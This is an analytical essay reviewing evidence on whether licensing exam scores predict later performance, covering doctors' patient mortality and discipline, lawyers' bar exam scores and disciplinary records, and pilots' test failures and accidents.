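On average, patients do slightly better under doctors with higher exam scores. In large American studies, about three or four fewer patients died per 1,000 hospital stays when the doctor scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. Medical boards also discipline high scorers less often. But the doctors in these studies had all passed a licensing exam and trained for years under supervision. The differences between them are too small for a patient or a regulator to learn much about any one doctor from an exam score.

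The studies use scores from the USMLE and from the certification exams that doctors usually take after residency, which are run by specialty boards such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). The organizations that run the exams also hold the scores, so their employees did much of the research.

### Deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals

*The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) compared doctors' exam scores with their patients' death rates, using hospital records collected by a Pennsylvania state agency. The study covered 60,958 hospital stays under 2,525 attending doctors who had gone to medical school abroad. For each standard deviation that a doctor scored higher on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, the part of the USMLE about diagnosing and managing patients, mortality was about 4% lower in relative terms, after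 adjusting for how ill the patients were and for features of the doctor and the hospital. (About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The doctors had taken the exam about a decade before they treated these patients.

Ten years later, a study with the same lead author included graduates of American schools. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined 196,881 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 for heart failure, heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or chronic lung disease. The 1,765 attending doctors described themselves as family physicians or general internists, and each had a combined score from all three Steps. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.5% lower odds of the patient dying in the hospital (95% confidence interval, about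 1% to 10% lower). Stays were also 1.3% shorter, a difference the researchers thought too small to matter in practice. The USMLE program's announcement, *New Study* (2023), reported the shorter stays without that caveat.

The most detailed criticism of the 2024 paper is *Journal Club*, a post on the physician Bryan Carmody's blog, The Sheriff of Sodium. Carmody notes that the researchers worked with the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the USMLE, and that candidates' exam fees paid for the study. No outside group can repeat the analysis, because nobody else has every doctor's scores. The researchers excluded patients who moved between hospitals, although small hospitals can transfer the patients most likely to die and large ones often can't. They also excluded doctors who called themselves hospitalists (doctors who specialize in caring for inpatients), which is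 odd in a study of hospital deaths.

Carmody thinks the most serious problem is that the study assigns each patient's death or survival to a single attending doctor, even though a patient with a heart attack sees emergency doctors, cardiologists, nurses and whoever is on call that night. If the records often credit the wrong doctor more or less at random, the mistakes should make the estimated effect of knowledge too small. They would produce a false association only if high-scoring doctors also tended to work with better colleagues.

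The hospitals where doctors work may well help explain the link between their exam scores and patient deaths. Residency programs have long used USMLE scores to choose among applicants, so a slightly higher score can lead to a better residency, then a better hospital with better specialists and nurses. Carmody suspects that the ranking of a doctor's medical school, or even the average income where the doctor was born, would predict patient deaths about as well as exam scores do.

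*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same Pennsylvania data with a model that separates differences among hospitals from differences among the doctors within them. The analysis kept one stay per patient, which left 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. The result hardly changed, with each standard deviation increase in score associated with 6% lower odds of death. In this sample 2.7% of patients died, so 6% lower odds means about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter, which would mean a gap of nearly 4 deaths per 1,000 patients.

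The reanalysis addresses some of the concern about modeling choices. It doesn't address the concern about independence, because NBME researchers conducted it and two of its four authors had also worked on the 2024 paper. It also doesn't fully address the concern about hospitals, because the model assumes that unmeasured differences in hospital safety are unrelated to the exam scores of the doctors who work there. Carmody argues that they are related.

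In the same model, Abulela and colleagues attribute about 12% of the variability in the likelihood of death to hospitals and 5% to doctors. The doctors' share is large compared with what the exam score explains. By the estimates in their final model, patients of a doctor who is one standard deviation worse than average, for reasons the model can't explain, have about 56% higher odds of dying, while one standard deviation of exam score changes the odds by 6%. Some of the 56% probably reflects patients who were sicker than their records show. Even so, most of the difference between safer and less safe doctors in these data comes from something other than their USMLE scores.

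Other characteristics of doctors were also more strongly associated with patient deaths than exam scores were. Carmody points out that in the 2024 paper, patients of female doctors had 18% lower odds of dying. In the reanalysis, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds. Yet doctors who trained abroad tend to do worse on licensing exams than home graduates (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016, *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*). Either these doctors have strengths that the exam misses, or the models don't fully account for which doctors treat which patients. If the second explanation is right, the 6% for exam scores is also in doubt, because it comes from the same models.

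### Colleagues at the same hospital

A better design compares doctors only with others at the same hospital, so the quality of the hospital can't explain the result. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study 6,898 hospitalists who finished residency between 2016 and 2018. It covers 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The patients' median age was 79. Hospitalists mostly treat whoever arrives during their shift, so the patients of two colleagues should be broadly similar.

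Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the ABIM certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to the hospital within a week of going home.

Overall, 35 of every 1,000 patients (3.5%) died within seven days. Eight percent of 35 is 2.8, so about 3 fewer patients died per 1,000 stays under the top-scoring quarter of doctors than under the bottom quarter, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 4.6. Even if the doctors caused the whole gap, moving patients from a typical bottom-quarter doctor to a typical top-quarter one would prevent about one death within seven days for every 360 stays.

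Over the study period, the average hospitalist had 66 of these stays and could expect 2.3 of the patients to die within a week. The difference between a top-quarter and a bottom-quarter doctor is about 0.2 deaths over those 66 stays, while luck alone commonly shifts a doctor's count by one or two, so nobody could tell from two doctors' death counts which had scored higher. A regulator is responsible for many more patients. If bottom-quarter doctors treated a quarter of the patients in this study, the gap comes to about 320 deaths.

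The absolute gap in mortality was about as large after 30 days as after a week. Mortality at 30 days was 3.5% lower under the top quarter of doctors, a smaller relative difference than at a week, but far more patients had died by then (88 per 1,000), so 3.5% amounts to 3.1 fewer deaths per 1,000. This suggests that the better-scoring doctors were not just postponing deaths by a few days, although the 30-day estimate is imprecise and could be close to zero.

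Doctors who scored in the top quarter also called in specialists 2.4% more often. This is one of the few findings in this literature about when doctors ask for help, which is part of judgment. It could mean doctors who know more are better at recognizing when a case is beyond them. The study can't show whether patients needed the extra consultations.

### What supervisors saw

Gray and colleagues also examined the ratings that each hospitalist received at the end of residency. American residency programs rate every resident on "milestones" covering medical knowledge, patient care, communication, professionalism and other competencies. Neither the overall rating nor the medical knowledge rating was associated with any outcome, even though the supervisors had watched these doctors treat patients for three years. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality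 than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that chance could easily explain.

ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) presents this as a victory for standardized exams over what Bradley Gray, the lead author, who works at ABIM, calls the "subjective judgments of evaluators." Another explanation, less flattering to the exam, is that the final ratings hardly distinguish among residents. Programs expect residents to be ready for unsupervised practice by graduation, and a supervisor who rates someone lower has to explain why that person is graduating. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from six months before graduation, partly because those vary more. The hospitalist study's result for overall ratings is also compatible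 with mortality up to 5% lower among patients of highly rated doctors, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

Chen and colleagues looked at a different outcome, patient experience, and found that the ratings did predict it. They followed 1,349 doctors, mostly in family medicine, into their first year of unsupervised practice and collected 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors whose supervisors had rated their communication highly got the top overall rating from 83.2% of patients, against 79.7% for doctors with lower communication ratings. The gap was similar for professionalism ratings. The sample is a small part of the 51,147 trainees with ratings, because most of the others went to workplaces that didn't use the same survey company. A good patient experience also doesn't mean the care was safe, and Chen and colleagues cite a study of general surgeons in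 which milestone ratings had no association with deaths or complications.

Exams and supervisors' ratings seem to measure different qualities. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* describes a family medicine study in which Step scores predicted residents' scores on later exams but did not correlate with their milestone ratings.

### Is the bottom quarter the problem?

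Under the minimum-competence theory of licensing, score differences should matter more among low scorers than among high scorers. Most of these studies can't test this because they report a single slope for all scores or compare only the top and bottom quarters of scorers. A more recent study reports results for each quarter.

ABIM (2025) describes research on its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, in which certified doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months instead of taking a long exam every ten years. The researchers matched the scores of more than 4,000 hospitalists with over 260,000 Medicare hospital stays. Per 1,000 stays, 4.1 fewer patients died within seven days when their doctor scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. For the two middle quarters, the differences from the bottom were 3.8 and 3.9, as quoted in Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised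 as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*. The top three quarters had nearly identical results and only the bottom quarter did worse, which is roughly what people assume when they set a minimum standard. But the confidence intervals are wide (0.5 to 7.7 for the top quarter), so the data would also fit a steady improvement from bottom to top.

The main complaint in Sensible Medicine is that the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so the scores didn't predict them in the ordinary sense. A doctor's knowledge probably doesn't change much in two years, and if it doesn't, the order matters little for whether scores identify better doctors. But a licensing exam has to predict what happens afterward, sometimes decades later, and this design can't test that. The study also included only doctors who had chosen this assessment, and three of its four authors worked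 for ABIM.

Sensible Medicine also argues that a difference of 0.4 percentage points is "pure noise," because many other things affect whether a hospital patient dies within a week. That makes me expect a small effect, but it could still be real, since a sample of 260,000 stays can average out a lot of chance variation.

A large sample can't remove bias. If low-scoring doctors' patients were slightly sicker in ways that don't appear in Medicare records, a gap of this size could arise even if the doctors were equally skilled.

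Sensible Medicine proposes settling the matter with a randomized trial that compares ABIM's testing with ordinary continuing education. Such a trial would show whether the testing requirement improves care, but not whether low scorers are worse doctors, which matters most for deciding whom to license.

Deaths are a crude measure of a doctor's decisions, and some researchers have looked at the decisions directly. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a 2008 study by Holmboe that divided doctors into quarters by their scores on ABIM's recertification exam. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 17% more likely to get all three recommended checks for diabetes (blood sugar control, blood fats and an eye exam). But even doctors who scored over 600 met all three measures only 40% of the time. Presumably nearly all of them knew that people with diabetes need eye exams.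 They may have lacked time, reminders or persistence with reluctant patients, none of which a knowledge exam measures.

Evidence from poorer countries is thin. Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues (2024), in *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*, studied 56 Ethiopian anesthetists and the records of 911 of their surgical patients. Each extra percentage point on the licensing exam went with 18% lower odds of a critical incident, such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure. A difference of one standard deviation, 8.5 points, would correspond to about 80% lower odds, which is hard to believe next to the 4% to 6% in Pennsylvania. Because the study included so few anesthetists, the direction of the result is more credible than its size. High scorers did not follow safety standards more closely or have more satisfied patients.

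### Discipline and complaints

Medical boards discipline doctors for many different things. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* counts 6,655 offenses in 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence made up 29% of the offenses, poor record-keeping 15%, inappropriate prescribing 13.5% and crime 9%. An exam of medical knowledge might predict negligence, but it is unlikely to predict fraud. Discipline is also rare, and much bad practice never leads to a case. In Canada, boards disciplined between 0.06% and 0.11% of doctors a year from 2000 to 2009, according to *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada*.

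Exam scores predict discipline. Cuddy and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice*, studied 164,725 graduates of American medical schools. A score one standard deviation higher on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge was associated with about 25% lower odds of discipline. Step 1, which mostly covers basic science, had no further association with discipline after the researchers accounted for the Step 2 score, so the part of the exam closer to clinical decisions was the better predictor. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found a similar link between poor results on two postgraduate exams and later sanctions.

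*Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action by State Licensing Boards* (Papadakis et al., 2008) compared exam scores with supervisors' ratings as predictors of discipline among 66,171 doctors who had trained in internal medicine. Gray's team later made a similar comparison for patient deaths. High scorers on the ABIM certification exam had about a 30% lower risk of discipline, while doctors whose supervisors had rated their professionalism low had about a 70% higher risk. Each measure predicted discipline after the researchers accounted for the other, so a board that used only the exam would have missed part of the risk.

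An exam can also test some of what supervisors notice. Canadian candidates take a clinical skills exam in which they interview and examine actors playing patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more complaints that regulators upheld or kept on file after investigating. The association remained after the researchers accounted for scores on medical knowledge and clinical decision-making. Some of these complaints could be about bedside manner when the care was sound, but a doctor who doesn't listen may also miss an important symptom. The USMLE dropped its similar exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in 2021.

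The best-known evidence about behavior comes from doctors' records as medical students. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis et al., 2005) compared 235 disciplined graduates of three medical schools with 469 classmates who had not been disciplined. The disciplined doctors had three times the odds of having a record of unprofessional behavior as students. The analysis adjusted for admission-test scores and failed courses, according to *Sex differences in medico-legal action against doctors*. The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, which was associated with more than eight times the odds of being disciplined. Low admission-test scores accounted for about 1% of the disciplinary cases, and unprofessional behavior for 26%.

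Even a record that triples the odds of discipline is a weak basis for predicting what one student will do. At the Canadian rate, boards discipline at most about 1% of doctors over ten years. Tripling the odds raises that to about 3%, so about 97 out of 100 students with such a record would not be disciplined in that time. Schools can reasonably use the record to decide whom to watch and help, but expelling every student who has one would be hard to justify.

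*Reading the Writing on the Wall* (Beason, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a small study, found a similar pattern in the files of 119 residents who entered one orthopedic surgery program between 1978 and 2013. Of the 42 with documented problems in training, 31% later had more than one sign of trouble, such as a failed board exam, a lost license or very bad patient reviews, compared with 6% of the others. Given one resident who later had trouble and one who didn't, the number of documented problems would identify the right one about 77% of the time, and scores on a yearly knowledge test about 70%. In a group this small, that difference could easily be chance. But the signs of trouble included failing an exam, which should if anything have favored the test scores.

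### Does having an exam make patients safer?

A link between scores and outcomes doesn't show that a licensing exam protects patients. Archer and colleagues reviewed research on national licensing exams from 2005 to 2015 for the British medical regulator, which was planning to introduce one. Of the 73 papers they included, only 24 had evidence about validity, and the rest were mostly opinion and debate. They accept that better doctors do better on the exams. But they found no evidence that patients did better after a country introduced a licensing exam, and no country had phased one in with a comparison group.

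They also repeat a common criticism that nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes. If so, the exam keeps few people out, and most of any benefit would have to come from what students learn while preparing for it. Abulela and colleagues argue that range restriction makes their 6% an underestimate, but if nearly everyone passes, correcting for those who never do would raise that figure only slightly.

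Later studies have made the association more credible, mainly because Gray's team compared doctors within the same hospital, but they haven't filled the gap that Archer and colleagues found. They also don't include anyone who passed the exams without the training, because no state would license such a person. So nobody knows how much of a high-scoring doctor's safety comes from the knowledge on the exam, and how much from the years of supervised work that every doctor in these studies had done.

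## Do bar exam scores predict misconduct or good lawyering?

New American lawyers have no equivalent of a medical residency. In most states, a law graduate who passes the bar exam and a character check can start taking clients alone. Without years of supervised work to even out high and low scorers, differences between them might be easier to see among lawyers than among doctors.

Lawyers with low bar exam scores seem to be disciplined more often, though mostly a decade or more after the exam. But when researchers in Nevada asked supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate new lawyers, the ratings were only very weakly related to exam scores.

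### What the exam tests, and what gets lawyers into trouble

For years, most states have used the Uniform Bar Exam, two days of multiple-choice questions, essays and short tasks such as writing a memo from a file of documents. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024), in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, object that it makes candidates memorize many legal rules but doesn't test whether they can interview a client, investigate facts, research an unfamiliar question or negotiate. They think this memorization may be dangerous, presumably because a new lawyer ought to look a rule up. A national study that Merritt co-wrote, based on 50 focus groups, divided minimum competence into 12 parts, including managing a workload and coping with stress. By their count, bar exams test fewer than half of these. All three favor other routes to a license, but the exam makers' own surveys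 of what new lawyers do list many of the same missing skills.

Lawyers typically face discipline for neglecting cases, ignoring clients' calls, mixing clients' money with their own, stealing it, or lying to a court. Ignorance of the law explains little of this. A lawyer who takes $20,000 from a client's account knows it is illegal. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline may not have known the deadline, or may just have had too many cases. So if exam scores do predict discipline, it isn't obvious why.

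### Estimating scores that California keeps private

The best-known evidence that bar exam scores predict misconduct is *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019). California was considering a lower pass mark, and Anderson and Muller wanted to know how much more discipline would follow. They collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. About 2.7% had been publicly disciplined, counting those who were disbarred or resigned with charges pending. Almost none of this discipline came in the first ten years of practice, but after 35 years about 5% of lawyers had a disciplinary record.

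California doesn't publish individual exam scores, so Anderson and Muller estimated each lawyer's score from the law school they attended. They converted the typical score of the school's entering students on the LSAT, the law school admissions test, into an expected bar exam score, so every graduate of a school got the same estimate. The estimates were close to some actual averages that California released for July 2016. The estimate was 1605 for Stanford, whose graduates averaged 1620, and 1570 for the University of Southern California, whose graduates averaged 1562. The pass mark at the time was 1440 out of 2000.

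They used these estimates and each lawyer's years in practice to model the chance of public discipline over a 35-year career. The estimated chance was 3.7% for a lawyer with the average score of people who pass on their first attempt, and 8.8% for one who barely passed. It was 19% for a lawyer who scored exactly 1330, the lower passing score that some law school deans wanted the state to adopt.

The last figure is the least certain. Everyone in the data had met California's actual standard, including graduates of schools with very low estimated average scores. The model treats each person as if they had scored near their school's average, and uses those records to predict what people who really scored 1330 would do. Anderson and Muller suspect that such people would do even worse, but say the figure could also be nearer 15%. They call the predictive power of their measures modest.

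Anderson and Muller also checked this in a way that doesn't depend on law schools. People who pass the exam in July join the bar in December, nearly all of them after passing on their first attempt. People who pass in February join in June, and most of them have failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had faced discipline, compared with 9.1% of the June group. After adjusting for the mix of first-time passers and repeaters in each group, they estimate about 3.8% for first-time passers and over 12% for repeaters. This is better evidence than the school averages because it reflects how individual lawyers did on the exam. The repeaters eventually reached the same pass mark, but probably with some luck, as their typical ability was nearer 1400.

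It's hard to learn anything from another of their findings, the low pass rate among disciplined lawyers who retake the exam. California often makes these lawyers retake it before they can return to practice, and only 37 of 360 such attempts between 2011 and 2018 succeeded. But many of them were probably decades out of law school, and we don't know how other lawyers of the same age would do.

### Low scores or risky jobs?

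Low scorers may get into trouble because of the jobs they end up in. Graduates of famous law schools often join large firms, where they may never touch a client's money. Others are more likely to work alone, handling their own billing and accounts. In one California review that Anderson and Muller cite, solo practitioners were the subject of two-thirds of complaints and 78% of the disciplinary cases the bar prosecuted to completion.

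Anderson and Muller accept this possibility and do not claim that low scores cause discipline. They argue that a lower pass mark would lead to more discipline whatever the reason, because it would admit more of the people who tend to face it. That forecast may be right, but it doesn't show that the exam detects bad lawyers. They acknowledge that men also face more discipline than women, and nobody proposes to license fewer men for that reason.

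*A literature review of some studies about the bar exam*, on Muller's blog Excess of Democracy, summarizes a Tennessee study by Jeffrey Kinsler (2018) that comes closer to measuring competence. The more attempts lawyers had needed to pass the exam, the more likely they were to face discipline, particularly early in their careers. The same was true of discipline specifically for incompetence or lack of diligence, which included failing to communicate with clients. Perhaps people who struggle to organize two months of study also struggle to organize a caseload. If so, the exam would be measuring diligence, which matters a great deal to clients, although the exam's writers never set out to measure it.

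### When four states began to require the exam

Some states used to let graduates of a local law school join the bar without taking the exam, an arrangement called diploma privilege that Wisconsin still has. Four states abolished it in the 1980s, and Kyle Rozema (2021) used that change to study the effect of the exam requirement. TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* reprints the abstract and conclusion.

In each of the four states, Rozema compared graduates of one law school who joined the bar before the rules changed with graduates who joined afterward. To account for wider trends in discipline, Rozema subtracted the change in discipline rates over the same period among lawyers in nearby states that had kept their rules. The requirement made no clear difference in the first ten years of practice, but within 25 years it had reduced the share of lawyers with a public sanction from 5.1% to 3.9%, or 12 fewer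 per 1,000 lawyers.

Archer and colleagues found nothing comparable for medical exams, but Rozema's study has weaknesses. The four states changed other licensing rules at about the same time, for instance by adding an ethics exam or barring applicants with felony convictions, so the 12 per 1,000 reflects the combined effect of all these changes. Rozema had to estimate how many lawyers joined after the change. All four states were small, and many of the comparison lawyers worked in big cities.

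The timing is also a little odd, because if the exam protects clients by keeping out people who don't know the law, the benefit should be largest in the early years, when lawyers have the least experience to make up for what they don't know. Discipline is so rare in those years that a real difference could be hard to see. But most of the benefit may have come from something other than legal knowledge.

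### Why states with higher pass marks don't have less discipline

Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the California Cut Score*, compared pass marks with the American Bar Association's discipline figures for up to 48 jurisdictions between 2013 and 2018. States with higher pass marks did not have fewer complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions. AccessLex, a nonprofit that supports legal education research, funded the study through a grant to Monterey College of Law, a California school that had campaigned for a lower pass mark.

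This finding and Anderson and Muller's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a state licenses 1,000 lawyers, and 50 of them (5%) face discipline over their careers. It then lowers its pass mark and admits another 150, each with a 14% chance of discipline, which is about halfway between Anderson and Muller's figures for scores of 1440 and 1330. That adds 21 disciplined lawyers, for a total of 71 out of 1,150, or 6.2%. So even if low scorers are nearly three times as likely to face discipline, the state's overall rate rises by only about one percentage point.

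A comparison across states could easily miss a change of that size because state bars differ in how many investigators they employ, which complaints they pursue and how often they punish lawyers publicly. The delay between exam and discipline makes the change even harder to detect. If other states resemble California, most of the lawyers disciplined in 2013 had taken the exam at least ten years earlier, in some cases under a different pass mark.

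The other way to reconcile the findings, which is less favorable to the exam, is that discipline depends mostly on the lawyer's job. Every state needs lawyers who work alone, handling divorces and small bankruptcies for clients with little money. A state with a high pass mark will fill those jobs with higher scorers, who may then attract about as many complaints as lower scorers do elsewhere. If so, raising the mark would do nothing for clients, even though low scorers within each state would still have worse records because they would still get the riskier jobs.

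State totals can't show which explanation is right. Rozema's result suggests that the licensing rules have a small but real effect. To settle the question, a state would have to match its confidential exam scores with its discipline records and account for where each lawyer works. Anderson and Muller urge states to match scores with discipline records before they change a pass mark.

The harm from a high passing mark is easier to measure. At California's old mark of 1440, about 81% of white candidates and 53% of Black candidates eventually passed, according to Winick and colleagues. They calculate that a mark of 1300 would have cut the gap from 27 percentage points to under 15. California lowered its mark to 1390 in 2020.

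### What supervisors and judges thought in Nevada

A study in Nevada examined how well new lawyers do ordinary legal work, rather than whether they are disciplined. According to UC Law SF (2025), a law school in San Francisco, the study began with an argument between the school's dean, David Faigman, who had attacked the bar exam in a newspaper article, and Rick Trachok, who chaired Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners and defended it. Faigman asked whether Trachok thought California lawyers were better than New York lawyers just because California had a higher pass mark. Neither had any data, so they joined seven others to conduct the study.

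*Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Of 1,414 lawyers who had practiced in Nevada for one to five years, 524 (37%) took part. Each participant filled in a self-evaluation and named supervisors, peers and judges who could rate their work (Kwon, Trachok and Faigman, *The Nevada Bar Exam Study*). The ratings covered legal reasoning, understanding of legal concepts, spotting the relevant facts and issues, organizing work, and writing.

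Scores on the multiple-choice part of the exam had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings, Faigman and Trachok wrote in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023). Scores on the written parts predicted the ratings no better overall, although judges' ratings, unlike those of other raters, rose modestly with them. That could be because judges mostly see lawyers' written arguments, the part of legal practice most like an exam essay. Judges also see many lawyers and may have less reason to rate them generously. But with several groups of raters and several parts of the exam to compare, one modest correlation could also have turned up by chance.

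UC Law SF also reports that nearly half of the lawyers who had failed on their first attempt did as well as those who had passed, or better. This is about what one would expect from a weak positive relationship. If the exam predicted nothing, about half of those who had failed would do at least as well as the typical lawyer who had passed.

The study has several limits, and most of them would make a real relationship look weaker:

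- Only lawyers who had passed received an invitation, as UC Law SF (2021) announced when the survey opened. This is the same range restriction as in the studies of doctors.
- Almost two-thirds of the eligible lawyers stayed out. Those who expected poor ratings had the most reason to.
- The lawyers chose their own raters, including two supervisors and two peers each, according to Nevada Lawyer (2021). Few people would nominate a supervisor who thinks badly of them, and if nearly everyone gets good ratings, the ratings can't be closely related to anything.

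The study is therefore decent evidence that, among lawyers who have passed, a higher score does little to help an employer predict the quality of their early work. It is much weaker evidence against having an exam at all. Kwon and colleagues say there is probably some score below which nobody should get a license.

The Nevada result doesn't conflict with the California findings either. The lawyers in the Nevada study had practiced for five years at most, and in California hardly any lawyers face discipline that early.

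The study changed Trachok's mind and helped change Nevada's rules. From February 2027, candidates there will take a shorter multiple-choice test of basic law, which they can take during law school, and a performance test after graduating. They must also do 60 hours of supervised practice, about a week and a half of full-time work. Someone will also need to check the new requirements against lawyers' later work.

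### Does checking character work better?

If lawyers get into trouble mainly through neglect and dishonesty, a character check might predict that trouble better than an exam does. Every US jurisdiction makes applicants show good moral character, usually by disclosing things like arrests, debts, lawsuits and past jobs. *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2013) examined the admission files of 6,159 lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992. About 2.5% later faced discipline.

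Many of the answers were associated with discipline, including overdue credit accounts, traffic violations, larger student loans and having been a party to a lawsuit. So were gender, law school grades and treatment for a psychological disorder. But all of these were very poor predictors because discipline is rare, which is also why medical students' conduct records predict it poorly. Even if defaulting on a student loan doubles a lawyer's risk of discipline, the risk only rises from 2.5% to 5%.

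Exam scores have the same problem. Anderson and Muller estimate that 91 out of 100 lawyers who barely passed in California would go 35 years without public discipline. They also reexamined the Connecticut results and found that failing the bar exam predicted discipline there even after accounting for many of the character questions. It no longer did once the model included law school grades and rank, which carry much the same information as exam scores. So the character file did not clearly predict discipline better than the academic record, and neither would justify refusing someone a license.

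Some of the predictors would also be harmful to use. If psychological treatment counted against applicants, students who needed help would have a reason to avoid it.

Levin and colleagues found that somewhat different factors predicted serious and minor discipline. They infer that the disciplined lawyers include at least two groups who misbehave in different ways, perhaps for different reasons. A single score, on an exam or a character check, is unlikely to identify both groups.

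### The new exam

In July 2026, some states began using a replacement, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, which puts more weight on skills. At its first sitting, internet problems delayed the start in Missouri (Houston, 2026, *Missouri bar exam finishes Wednesday after internet issues caused delays on Tuesday*). Washington State had to cancel the exam because of hardware and configuration faults (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*).

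It will take at least a decade to learn whether the new scores predict discipline, because so few lawyers are disciplined sooner than that. Ratings like Nevada's could be available within a few years. Until then, the case for the new exam has to rest mostly on its content.

Washington may have accidentally created a useful comparison when it held a makeup exam in September for 171 candidates and let others join the bar without an exam. Researchers could follow both groups, as Rozema did with diploma privilege. But the groups are small, and the candidates chose their own group. At California's rate, only eight or nine of 171 lawyers would face discipline in 35 years, so ratings or reviews of their work would be more informative than discipline records.

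### Complaints are a poor count of mistakes

A lawyer's mistake enters the public record only if someone notices it and complains, and the bar then investigates, finds enough evidence and chooses a public penalty. Many mistakes must go unnoticed. A client who follows a lawyer's advice to settle a $100,000 case for $40,000 will probably never learn that the advice was bad. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until after the client dies. Nobody knows what share of errors is reported to a state bar, but it is probably small.

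The missing cases may not be random, which would make them matter more. Clients of solo lawyers may complain more readily than large companies, which can change firms instead. Anderson and Muller suggest that graduates of elite schools may be better at hiding misconduct or fighting the charges. If so, part of the link between scores and discipline reflects who gets caught.

Discipline records are most useful for comparing groups of lawyers who answer to the same bar over the same years, such as California's first-time passers and repeaters. A threefold difference in discipline rates between those two groups probably reflects a real difference in serious failures, though the groups' different jobs may explain part of it. A clean record is very weak evidence of an individual lawyer's good judgment, because about 97% of California lawyers have one and they can't all have good judgment.

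Merritt and colleagues think there are few, if any, independent measures of a professional's competence. The closest substitute might be to have experienced lawyers review randomly chosen closed case files without knowing who did the work. That would be slow and expensive, and client confidentiality would make it harder. Reviewing an AI agent's work should be easier because its operator can keep a full record of what it did in every case. A board that licensed agents would therefore have less excuse to wait for complaints before reviewing their work.

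## Do pilot tests predict errors in the air?

Pilots take more tests than doctors or lawyers, and airline pilots keep taking them until they retire. Among Americans who fly small private planes, those who have failed more tests seem to have more accidents. There seems to be no strong study of whether airline pilots' test results predict accidents, largely because airliners so rarely crash. Researchers can instead watch airline pilots deal with emergencies in simulators, where pilots have often handled a familiar emergency much worse when they didn't know it was coming.

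### Tests from the first license to retirement

An American who wants a private pilot's license first takes a 60-question multiple-choice knowledge test on subjects such as weather, navigation and regulations, and needs 70% to pass. The candidate then takes a practical test, in which an examiner questions them and flies with them through maneuvers and simulated emergencies. Pilots take further tests to fly in cloud by instruments alone (the instrument rating) or to fly for pay. Jets and large aircraft also require a type rating, a separate qualification for each model, which airline pilots usually earn in a simulator.

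Airline pilots then go back to the simulator for checks, typically once or twice a year. Private pilots need a review only every two years. They spend at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an instructor, who decides whether their flying is still satisfactory.

Pilots are retested partly because ordinary flying gives them little practice at emergencies. Most airline pilots will never have an engine fail on takeoff outside a simulator. Automation also takes over much of the routine work. Casner (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that pilots who rely on automation still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. The thinking skills they need for manual flying seem to depend on how actively they supervise the automation.

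Procedures also change. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots were once taught to respond by adding power and losing as little altitude as possible, but manufacturers now want them to push the nose down first. A pilot who passed a test on the old procedure and never took another might still have the wrong habit.

### Private pilots who fail tests

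The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the US. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005) describes a study of 72 accidents involving small aircraft in cloud or poor visibility. The investigators compared these with 135 flights that had passed safely through similar weather at about the same time and place. Every pilot they contacted agreed to take part, so refusals can't have biased the comparison group.

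The investigators then looked up each pilot's record on the government's knowledge and practical tests. For both kinds of test, pilots who had passed fewer than 70% of their attempts were more common in the accident group. Everyone in the study had eventually passed, like the repeaters in California's bar exam data, so the study compares pilots who struggled to pass with pilots who didn't.

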